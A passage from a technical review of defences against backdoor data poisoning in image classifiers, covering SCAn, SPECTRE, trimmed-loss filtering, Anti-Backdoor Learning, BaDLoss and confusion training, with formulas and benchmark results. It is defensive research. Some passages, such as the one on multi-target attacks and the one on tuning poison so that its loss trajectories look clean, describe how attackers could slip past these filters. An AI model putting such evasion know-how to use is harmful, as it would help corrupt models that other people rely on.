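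SCAn needed little clean data in these tests. A reference set equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough to find a single target class, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the reference images were poisoned. Attacks on many classes at once are harder to detect because they raise the median against which SCAn judges each class. With a reference set of 1%, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight triggers with eight targets. It needed a reference set of 18% to find 21 target classes among the 43 road-sign classes.

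SCAn did much worse in a recent comparison by Yang, Huang and colleagues (*SCR*, 2026), failing to identify the poisoned class in seven of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In the other five, it removed 90–100% of the poison and almost no clean images. One of the failures was against Tang and colleagues' own attack, with the same numbers of altered images as in their original experiment. Yang and colleagues used a different network and supplied 300 clean images instead of 1,000, but it is not clear which difference mattered. SCAn also failed in three of nine tests on CIFAR-100 and three of nine on Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class set). Both datasets have more classes than CIFAR-10, which gave SCAn more clean images in total.

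### SPECTRE step by step

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) does not need a clean reference set. It takes a class's representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and an assumed poison rate $\varepsilon$, defined here as the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones in the target class, and proceeds as follows.

**1. Projection.** The method subtracts the class mean and keeps only the coordinates along the $k$ directions of greatest variance. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this reduced 4,096 numbers per image to at most about 100. The direction that separates the poison must be among these $k$, but it doesn't have to be the top one.

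**2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance.** SPECTRE uses an algorithm from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017). The algorithm pairs up the samples and divides the difference within each pair by $\sqrt{2}$, which cancels the mean and preserves the covariance. It then checks whether any quadratic function of these differences varies more than it would for Gaussian data. If one does, it discards the samples with the most extreme values and checks again. Once the data pass this check, a similar procedure estimates the mean. The discarded samples are left out of these estimates but still go on to the next step.

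**3. Whiten.** With the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$, compute

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

for every sample, clean or poisoned.

**4. Score.** Let $\tilde\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i \tilde h_i \tilde h_i^\top$ be the second-moment matrix of the whitened samples. The quantum entropy (QUE) score of sample $i$ is

$$\tau_i^{(\alpha)} = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

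where $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde\Sigma$.

**5. Removal and retraining.** The method deletes the $1.5\varepsilon n$ samples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The factor of 1.5 comes from the spectral filter.

The score in step 4 adapts a general outlier score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019). It is a weighted sum of the squares of a sample's components along the directions of the whitened data. A direction with second moment 1, as expected for clean data, gets weight 1. The direction with the largest second moment gets weight $e^\alpha$, and directions with second moments in between get intermediate weights.

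At $\alpha = 0$ all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in the spectral filter. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which makes the top weight about 55. If the poison affects one direction out of 60, that direction gets nearly half the total weight, compared with one sixtieth at $\alpha = 0$.

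Filtering can fail at either extreme of $\alpha$. The table shows how many poisoned images remain after filtering with different values of $\alpha$. In the attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned image carries only one of those pixels, which spreads the poison over more directions.

| Attack | Poisoned images | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=8$ | $\alpha=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
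| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 118 images in the top row are surprising, because this attack contains the most poison and should be the easiest to find. Hayase and colleagues explain that the poisoned images differed a lot from one another as well as from the clean ones, which added variance in many directions. The top direction was 35.7° away from the line between the two centres. Scoring by length works well in that case because it adds up all the directions. With only 62 poisoned images, the poison stood out in a single direction, and including the others diluted the signal.

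### What whitening gained

Hayase and colleagues ran a wider comparison that included the one-pixel attack in which the spectral filter failed against 250 marked trucks labelled as deer. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no filter | Spectral filter: poison removed, attack success after | Clustering: poison removed, attack success after | SPECTRE: poison removed, attack success after |
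|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471, 0.4% | 375, 82.0% | 500, 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103, 88.0% | 54, 90.4% | 249, 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0, 83.4% | 11, 84.2% | 122, 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0, 51.9% | 2, 29.7% | 59, 0.0% |

The SPECTRE paper concludes that the spectral filter fails when there are between about 64 poisoned images, the number at which the attack begins to work, and about 256. SPECTRE worked in this range. It also removed all 62 altered images in a clean-label attack that succeeded 85.6% of the time, while the spectral filter found none of them.

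An experiment that removed parts of SPECTRE shows that much of the improvement comes from the robust covariance estimate. Of 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, the filter removed none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance of the class, and 124 with the robust covariance. When the 125 images each carried one of two faint wave patterns instead, the counts were 0, 0 and 124, in the same order. These results are consistent with the two-dimensional example.

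In the row with 125 poisoned images, the spectral filter removed 187 clean deer images and no poison, and attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of clean data. That is possible, because removing only clean images increases the poisoned share of the class, but here the share rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

Chance is at least as good an explanation, because each figure comes from a single training run. Attack success rose to 84.2% even when clustering removed 11 of the poisoned images, which suggests that 62.7% was low by chance. Hayase and colleagues also ran the one-pixel attack with 125 images on other pairs of classes. In the four cases where the spectral filter removed no poison, attack success changed by −9.3, −0.8, +0.1 and +0.5 percentage points. A filter that uses the wrong direction wastes clean data and leaves the backdoor in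 place, but these experiments do not show that it makes the backdoor stronger.

### What SPECTRE needs

The robust estimator's guarantee holds only when the clean data are Gaussian and there are at least on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For $k = 60$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, that is about 1.4 million samples before constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee, like the one for the spectral filter, therefore does not cover the experiments, and the evidence that the estimates are good enough is that the filter works.

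If $k$ is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If $k$ is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean data are far from Gaussian, and the covariance estimate breaks down. Catching one clean-label attack required $k$ of at most about 55, while catching a weak two-pixel attack required at least about 85. Fixing $k$ at 20 gave an average recall of 77% over all the attacks and a worst case of 0%; fixing it at 100 gave 87% and 4%.

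SPECTRE therefore tries many values of $k$. For each one, it removes the suspicious samples, whitens the whole class with the covariance of the remaining samples, and computes the average QUE score. A high average means some samples look very unusual compared with the retained data, which should happen when the filter has removed the right samples. Choosing the $k$ with the highest average gave a mean recall of 98.2% and a minimum of 87.1%, close to the best any choice of $k$ could achieve.

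SPECTRE uses the same average to identify the target class. It runs the search on every class and picks the one with the highest value. It picked correctly for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. But it always picks exactly one class, even when the data are clean, and if an attacker targeted two classes, the poison in at least one of them would remain.

The defender must also supply the poison rate, which affects both the robust estimate and the number of samples removed. Hayase and colleagues found that recall changed little when they removed somewhat more or fewer than $1.5\varepsilon n$ samples, as long as they removed at least as many samples as were poisoned.

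Even with the right settings, some poison is hard to separate. Hayase and colleagues marked 125 dog images with three pixels and labelled them as cats. SPECTRE removed only one of these images, and attack success rose from 53% to 67%. They suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean images at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

In the 2026 comparison, Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples. Its recall on CIFAR-10 was between 83% and 100% in the seven attacks with 500 poisoned images, about a tenth of the target class, and averaged 86.0% over all twelve attacks. The averages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were 65.6% and 66.1%.

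Much of that drop probably comes from the amount of poison. Both datasets have 500 training images per class, so an attacker who mislabels 1% of Tiny ImageNet adds 1,000 poisoned images to a class with 500 clean ones. In 14 of the 18 tests on these two datasets, poison made up about half of the target class or more. Robust estimators rely on most samples being clean, and otherwise may learn the poison's covariance instead. Against a simple patch trigger at 1% on Tiny ImageNet, SPECTRE had a recall of 50.8% and a false positive rate of 0.50%, which means it removed about 508 of the 1,000 poisoned images and about 495 of the 500 clean images in the target class.

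A clean reference set avoids this problem because the filter can use it to tell which group is normal. In the same test, SCAn, which uses such a set, removed 99.8% of the poison and almost no clean images. Yang and colleagues' own filter, SCR, also uses clean references, 30 per class. It approximates each sample's representation with a weighted average of clean representations from the same class, subtracts that average, and looks for a shift that many of the remainders share. Its average recall was above 99.7% on all three datasets, with false positive rates below 2%.

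SCR still depends on identifying the poisoned class. Like SCAn, it compares classes and filters only those that stand out. When Yang and colleagues switched off that comparison, recall hardly changed, but the filter removed between 47% and 63% of all clean images.

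## Filtering by training loss, once or in rounds

Training loss is a single number per sample, so a defender can rank the whole training set by loss and remove one end of the ranking without first identifying the poisoned class. The difficulty is knowing which end holds the poisoned samples. In 2018, Shen and Sanghavi removed the samples with the highest loss and stopped several backdoors, but Li, Koren and colleagues found in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) that poisoned samples had the lowest loss.

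### Iterative trimmed loss minimization

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the total loss over all $n$ samples. Shen and Sanghavi start from a variant used in robust statistics, the trimmed-loss estimator, which counts only the samples that the model fits best. Write $\ell_{(1)}(\theta) \le \ell_{(2)}(\theta) \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}(\theta)$ for the losses of the $n$ samples in increasing order. The estimator is then

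$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_{(j)}(\theta), \qquad m = \alpha n \ \text{(rounded down)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of samples to keep. The other samples add nothing to the total, so badly fitting ones have no influence. In linear regression, this estimator can tolerate corruption of up to half of a large dataset, but computing it exactly is hard even there. Iterative trimmed loss minimization approximates it by alternating between selecting the $\alpha n$ samples with the lowest loss and training a new model on them.

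The first model can come from training on the full dataset. If each training run finds the best possible fit, neither selecting samples nor retraining can raise the total loss of the kept samples, so it falls until it settles. The procedure may settle on a poor solution, and Shen and Sanghavi retrain their deep networks from random weights in every round to make this less likely.

Their clearest evidence for repeating the steps comes from an experiment with wrong labels rather than backdoors. They used 5% of the MNIST digits and, within each class, gave some images the same wrong label. With 60% of the labels correct, a network trained on all of these images reached 66.69% accuracy. One round of trimming raised this to 74.29% and five rounds to 84.98%, while a network trained on only the correctly labelled images reached 92.44%.

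The benefit of extra rounds shrank quickly as the data became cleaner. With 80% of labels correct, one round gave 91.38% accuracy and five gave 91.93%; with 90% correct, one gave 92.63% and five gave 92.68%. A CIFAR-10 training set with 250 poisoned images is 99.5% clean. Extra rounds might still matter there, because accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has a backdoor, but Shen and Sanghavi did not publish a one-round result for their backdoor test.

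Repeated rounds can also make a poor initial selection worse. In another experiment, they trained an image generator on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of clothing, treating the clothing as the contamination. When clothing made up 30% of the data, digits rose from 78% of the selected images after one round to 97% after five. When clothing made up 40%, the selection was discarding digits and keeping clothing by the fifth round, even though digits were still the majority.

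### A convergence theorem that leaves out triggers

Shen and Sanghavi prove that the method works for certain linear models. Clean samples follow $y = \phi(x)^\top\theta^\star + e$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features, $\theta^\star$ holds the true coefficients and $e$ is random noise of size $\sigma$. Bad samples have $y = r + e$, where $r$ can be anything. With high probability, each round then satisfies

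$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^\star\| \le \kappa_t\,\|\theta_t - \theta^\star\| + c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma + \frac{c_2\,\xi_t}{n}\,\sigma, \qquad \kappa_t \le \tfrac12,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $\xi_t$ depends on the size of the features. The error at least halves in each round until the noise terms dominate. Those terms do not vanish as the dataset grows, so the estimate stays slightly wrong however much data there is.

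The theorem has four conditions. The share of the data that the defender keeps must be smaller than the clean share, which must itself exceed some constant. With $d$ features, there must be at least on the order of $d \log d$ samples. The features must also be "regular", which means roughly that any large enough subset of the samples determines all the coefficients.

The theorem does not cover backdoors, because it assumes that bad samples have wrong outputs but ordinary inputs, and a trigger changes the input. Suppose a feature $z$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and every poisoned sample has $c$ added to its correct output. Without noise, a model with the true coefficients and a coefficient of $c$ on $z$ fits every sample exactly, so its trimmed loss is zero. The clean model, which has the true coefficients but ignores $z$, also has a trimmed loss of zero, since the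 estimator can drop the poisoned samples. Minimising the trimmed loss therefore does not favour the clean model over the backdoored one.

This example breaks the regularity condition. Every sample in a large, entirely clean subset has $z = 0$, so the subset cannot determine the coefficient on $z$. The procedure can find either of the two models, depending on where it starts and how long it trains.

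### The backdoor test of 2018

Shen and Sanghavi tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the attack Tran and colleagues had used, adding 250 images marked with an X or an L (5% of the target class). They set $\alpha = 0.98$, so each round discarded about 1,000 images, four times the number of poisoned images. They stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained the network fully in the fifth.

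Across four pairs of classes, attack success fell from 96.3–98.1% to 0.1–1.3%, and clean accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. Even if the final round discarded every poisoned image, it also discarded about 750 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.5%.

The method worked poorly without early stopping, although Shen and Sanghavi give no figures. This fits the linear example, in which the trimmed loss cannot rule out a model that has learned the trigger. The scoring model has to learn what birds look like before it learns the trigger, and the defender has to score the images in between. A defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot directly see when the model learns the trigger.

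### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and a similar network, but with much more poison. They altered 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images, with each of nine attacks, and plotted the average loss of the poisoned and clean images during training. For all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images fell faster than the loss on the clean images in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

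Their explanation is that a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary classification. Clean images of birds differ in pose, colour and background, while the poisoned images share a trigger that always predicts the same label. Later work by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, supports this. They gave an image network a second, much simpler path from the input to the classifier. Early in training, under five attacks, the simple path had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network.

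Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses this difference in two stages. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x,y) - \gamma\big)\cdot \ell(x,y)\Big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

While a sample's loss is above $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. When the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training raises it again. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the sample's label a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, so clean samples should stay near that level.

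The same rule applies to poisoned samples. Li and colleagues say that these escape because their loss falls so quickly, and the gradient of the loss may explain how. Its size with respect to the network's score for label $y$ is $1 - p_y(x)$, which is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.01 for a sample that has already reached a probability of 99%. Training therefore does little to push a sample back toward the threshold once its loss has fallen far below it.

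At the end of this stage, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. The authors then trained the network on the full dataset for 60 epochs to restore its clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{2} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_b}[\ell],$$

where $\hat D_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat D_c$ is everything else. The minus sign makes the network *unlearn* the isolated samples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. ABL is therefore not a filter in the strict sense, because the final model has trained on all of the poison and the isolated samples serve to undo the damage.

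The modified loss made isolation much more accurate. With a *BadNets* trigger in 10% of the images, the 1% with the lowest loss after ordinary training were only 26% poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, compared with about 10% for random selection. With the modified loss and $\gamma = 0.5$, every isolated image was poisoned. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%.

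### Why not just delete the low-loss samples?

Li and colleagues considered deleting the low-loss samples early in training but rejected the idea for two reasons. First, the loss of poisoned samples falls rapidly only on average. Some still have a high loss and would survive the filter, and strong attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Second, many clean samples also reach a low loss if training continues past about 20 epochs, which makes the filter inaccurate.

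Their experiments support the first reason, but also show that the removal budget matters. When they deleted the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, attack success stayed at 100%, as expected with nine tenths of the poison still in the data. When they deleted 20%, twice the amount of poison, attack success after retraining fell to 11.2% and clean accuracy was 86.0%. Unlearning with only 1% isolated reduced attack success to 3.0% with the same clean accuracy. Its main advantage is that the defender needs to find only a sample of the poison, whereas deletion requires finding nearly all of it.

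In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) later found ABL to be less reliable. They tested it in 30 combinations of dataset, network and attack, mostly with 10% of the training set poisoned. Attack success stayed above 97% in three: faint blended-pattern attacks on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, and an image-warping attack on GTSRB. ABL also lowered average clean accuracy from 93.7% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and from 57.0% to 47.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

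These results favor ABL because Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of $\gamma$ and used the one that defended best, which a defender who does not know the trigger could not do. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best value varied from one attack to another. Li and colleagues had concluded that $\gamma$ hardly mattered, but they had measured isolation against only one type of trigger.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

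Li and colleagues comment that Shen and Sanghavi tested only simple attacks in the style of *BadNets*. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *BadNets* was also one of the nine attacks in which Li and colleagues found lower loss on the poison. A more obvious difference is the amount of poison, which was 250 images in Shen and Sanghavi's study and 5,000 in Li and colleagues'.

A simplified model shows how the amount could reverse the result. Suppose the trigger adds a feature of size $s$ to a share $\varepsilon$ of the whole training set, and let $w$ be the weight that connects this feature to the target class. Gradient descent on the average loss increases $w$ at the rate

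$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \varepsilon\, s\,(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the target class on poisoned samples, assumed here to be the same for all of them. The trigger's contribution to the score for the target class is $sw$, so it grows at the rate $\varepsilon s^2 (1-p)$. Other things being equal, 5,000 poisoned images build up this contribution 20 times as fast as 250, and a trigger twice as strong builds it up four times as fast.

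Meanwhile, the network learns to recognise planes from the clean images, at a speed that hardly depends on $\varepsilon$. As it does, its loss on a marked plane labelled "bird" rises, until the trigger's contribution outweighs the evidence that the picture shows a plane. This could take many epochs if the poison is weak and there is little of it, and the poisoned images have a high loss during that time. With a large amount of strong poison, it could happen within the first epoch or two. If this account is right, the two papers describe different parts of the same process.

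Experiments confirm parts of this account. Li and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set and found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found the same on CIFAR-10 and also that stronger triggers speed up learning. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that at low poison rates, networks make less confident predictions on poisoned samples, even when the trigger is conspicuous. It attributes this to the network having too few of these samples to associate their original content firmly with the target class.

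The most direct evidence comes from Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They blended a random noise pattern into CIFAR-10 images. The poisoned images were substantially harder for the network to learn than clean ones when there were few of them, but easier when there were enough. The paper does not report the poisoning rate at which this changed.

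The amount of poison may explain the original disagreement, but no experiment in these papers tested this by raising the number of poisoned images from 250 to 5,000 with Shen and Sanghavi's X and L triggers. Other differences between the experiments could also matter.

Data augmentation may be one reason poisoned samples do not always have lower loss than clean ones. In some of the *BackdoorBench* experiments with the *BadNets* trigger, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the attack worked very well on test images. The suggested reason is that random cropping sometimes cut the small trigger out of the training images, leaving an ordinary picture with a wrong label. Li and colleagues trained their backdoored networks without augmentation. Alex and colleagues also switched it off in the runs in which their filter records losses, but they still found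 attacks that the network learned slowly, so cropping does not explain every case.

The training procedure can also reverse the order of the losses. Zhao and Wressnegger describe a defence that first trains a network without labels and then fits only the last layer to the labels. Poisoned samples end up with the higher loss, probably because training without labels groups images by content. A marked plane labelled "bird" stays among the planes, so the last layer is hard to fit to that label. Several defences use this kind of split by loss to grow a clean set.

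How well loss filtering works should also depend on the type of poison. A mislabelled image of a plane contradicts its label, so its loss is high until the network learns the trigger. A clean-label image of a bird shows a bird, so its loss may never be high unless the attacker has distorted the image enough to make the bird hard to recognise. Shen and Sanghavi's backdoor test included only mislabelled images.

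Whether to remove the samples with the highest or lowest training loss appears to depend on the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger, which a defender does not know in practice. Choosing the wrong end of the ranking discards clean data and keeps the backdoor.

### Using the whole loss trajectory

Alex and colleagues avoid the choice by removing samples that the network learns either unusually fast or unusually slowly. Their one-shot filter, BaDLoss, needs a clean reference set of 250 images.

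1. Train a network on the suspect data, including the clean reference images, for 30 epochs.
2. After each epoch, record the loss of every sample. Sample $i$ then has a loss trajectory $\mathbf{s}_i = \big(\ell_i(\theta_1), \ell_i(\theta_2), \dots, \ell_i(\theta_{30})\big)$, where $\theta_t$ is the network after epoch $t$.
3. Find the 50 reference images whose trajectories are closest to $\mathbf{s}_i$ and compute the average distance to them. This is the sample's score.
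4. Remove the 40% of samples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The procedure leaves out any epoch whose average training loss is more than twice the recent average, because sudden spikes would distort the distances.

A loss trajectory contains more information than a single loss. Two samples can have the same loss after 30 epochs even if the network learned one immediately and the other only near the end. Comparing each sample with its *nearest* reference images also allows for clean data that varies in difficulty, since a hard but clean image should resemble at least some hard reference images.

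Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, one at a time, most of them with about 1% of the training set poisoned. BaDLoss reduced average attack success from 79.2% without a defence to 4.0%, but clean accuracy also fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. On GTSRB, where they did not retune the settings, BaDLoss reduced average attack success only from 74.4% to 32.7%.

They also tried a modified version of ABL that deletes the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrains, because the original unlearning step was unstable in their tests. This version had no benefit in the single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, where average attack success was 81.3%. When the attack put a small patch in 500 images, its success rate was 92.4%, compared with 92.9% without a defence. The filter deleted about 7,500 images, 15 times the number poisoned, but left enough poisoned images for the attack to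 succeed.

Li and colleagues also tested ABL against a *BadNets* trigger in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but they reduced attack success to 3.0%. The results may differ because unlearning can work after finding only some of the poison, and because the two teams used different networks and versions of the trigger. The comparison shows that deleting low-loss samples can fail even with a large removal budget, but not whether poison at this rate generally has a low loss.

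### Several attacks at once

A dataset collected from the web could contain poison from more than one attacker. Alex and colleagues tested this case by combining all seven attacks in CIFAR-10 and six of them in GTSRB. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried two triggers. Poisoned images made up about 8% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 10% for GTSRB.

The networks learned most of the backdoors together and kept almost all of their clean accuracy. Some attacks worked better in combination. A single-pixel trigger on GTSRB succeeded 1.0% of the time on its own and 93.1% when combined with the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, which put a small patch in the same corner, made the network rely on that part of the image.

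The table gives average attack success rates after each defence. "Separate" means the dataset contained one attack at a time. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. It treats a class as suspicious if its pattern is much smaller than the others.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, combined | GTSRB, separate | GTSRB, combined |
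|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Deleting the lowest-loss 15% | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Neural Cleanse is the clearest example of a defence that fails against combined attacks. It had the lowest average of any defence against separate attacks on GTSRB, but its results against the combined attacks are the same as with no defence, which suggests that it removed nothing. It looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small, but when an attacker has targeted many classes, the typical pattern is also small. SCAn has a similar weakness because it compares each class with the median.

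The spectral filter also did worse against combined attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of the blended patterns succeeded 1.9% of the time after filtering when used alone and 99.8% of the time in the mixture. The success rate of *Narcissus* rose from 33.9% to 94.7%. A small patch succeeded 88.6% of the time even on its own, so this version of the filter was unreliable against single attacks too. Deleting low-loss samples worked better against the mixture on CIFAR-10 than against separate attacks, but it still left an average success rate of 63.9%.

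BaDLoss was the only defence in the table with a low average attack success rate in both combined tests. Even so, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and an attack that alters the image's frequency components succeeded 49.3% of the time on GTSRB.

Alex and colleagues removed 40% of the data with BaDLoss but only 15% with each of the spectral and low-loss filters, so part of BaDLoss's advantage may come from removing more data. In the combined test on CIFAR-10, at least 16,000 of the 20,000 images BaDLoss removed must have been clean, which is a false positive rate of more than a third. Its clean accuracy in that test was 88.4%, compared with 91.8% without a defence.

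The scores must still have been informative, because BaDLoss reduced the success of the small patch on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 1.0% when the patch was the only attack. Removing 40% of the images at random would leave about 300 of 500 poisoned images, and Hayase and colleagues found that a one-pixel attack can work with far fewer.

Alex and colleagues expect the method to remove too many samples from rare classes, because the loss on those samples tends to be less stable. They also expect it to work much worse when a network learns without labels by comparing images, because earlier research found that clean and poisoned samples behave more alike in that setting.

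BaDLoss also depends on poisoned samples having unusual trajectories. The random-noise attack was harder to learn than clean data at a low poison rate and easier at a high one, so at some rate in between it may be about as hard. An attacker who found that rate, or adjusted the trigger to have the same effect, could make the poisoned trajectories resemble those of the reference images.

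## Iterative filters that isolate the poison or grow a clean set

The spectral, clustering and loss-based filters mostly look for traces that ordinary training happens to leave. Qi and colleagues point out that these traces can be weak and that an attacker can suppress them, but that only the defender controls training once the data have arrived. The defender can therefore train a scoring model specifically to behave differently on clean and poisoned samples, even if it classifies poorly.

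Confusion training is an iterative filter that trains a network to recognise little except the trigger. Other iterative methods grow a set of trusted samples and try to keep poisoned ones out. Both approaches use the samples selected in one round to train the model that scores samples in the next, so later rounds can reduce earlier mistakes or add to them.

### Confusion training, line by line

Confusion training needs a clean reference set. One round works as follows.

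1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way. It will usually learn the backdoor.
2. Draw a random batch of suspect images $\tilde X$ with their given labels $\tilde Y$, and a random batch of clean reference images $X'$.
3. Give each reference image a random *wrong* label. Call these labels $Y^*$.
4. Take one gradient step on the combined loss
$$\ell_{\text{ct}} = \frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde X), \tilde Y\big) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell\big(f(X'), Y^*\big)}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 20.$$
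5. Repeat steps 2–4 6,000 times, drawing new wrong labels each time.
6. Run every suspect image through the network and flag those whose given label matches the network's prediction.

In the example of the birds and marked planes, real birds in the suspect batch carry the label "bird", but the wrongly labelled batch attaches other labels to similar pictures and has 19 times the weight. The network therefore stops fitting most real birds. It still fits the marked planes, because the grey pixel never appears in the reference set and so no wrong label counteracts the link between the pixel and "bird".

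The wrong labels have to keep changing because a network could memorise a fixed set and still fit all the suspect data, and step 6 would then flag everything. Excluding the correct label also helps because it pushes the share of clean labels the network matches below the 10% expected from random guessing with ten classes. The defender does not need to label the reference images by hand, since the network from step 1 is usually accurate enough to supply the labels to avoid.

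Qi and colleagues train in this way six times. After each of the first five rounds, they rank the whole original dataset by loss and train the next network on only the samples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, they keep 25,000 images for the second round, then 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500. The table shows what fraction of each round's training set would be poisoned if no poisoned image were dropped.

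| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The defender uses the sixth network to score all 50,000 images instead of just deleting the last 500. The network can therefore flag thousands of poisoned images after training on a few hundred.

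A final check limits the damage to clean classes. For each class, the filter compares how well the images are described by one Gaussian distribution and by two, one for the images that the network fits and one for the rest. If two describe the class much better, the filter treats it as a possible target class and deletes the images that the network fits. Otherwise, it leaves the class unchanged.

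### Results and stress tests

Qi and colleagues ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, three times each, mostly at the lowest poison rates that still gave a strong attack. They then varied the conditions. The 1% poison rates in the table are all percentages of the whole training set.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 reference images | 96.0–100% | 0.3–3.5% | 0.1–3.7% |
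| GTSRB, 2,000 reference images | 94.2–100% | 0–2.6% | 0.2–1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 reference images | 84.3–100% | 2.0–21.4% | 0–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger shifts every class to the next, 1% poison | 86.6% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation as the trigger, 1% poison | 83.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet-1K, three attacks, 1% poison | 99.5–100% | 0.1% | 0–0.1% |
| Ember (malware), two attacks, 1% poison | 99.8–99.9% | 3.0% | 0% |

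These results are strong, especially against triggers that differ from image to image. Confusion training caught at least 96.5% of the poison in each of the three such attacks on CIFAR-10. Many classical data-cleaning tools still struggle with these triggers, according to a 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues.

The size of the reference set mattered most for the false positive rate. The filter removed 12.5% of a clean CIFAR-10 with 250 reference images and 2.2% with 2,000. A small set represents the clean data less well, so the wrong labels disrupt fewer ordinary associations. Clean accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%, because CIFAR-10 can lose many images without much harm.

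The method also gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, even though Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each network. They suspect that the method needs a network that is easy to train. A defender using an unsuitable network might not notice the failure, because measuring recall requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

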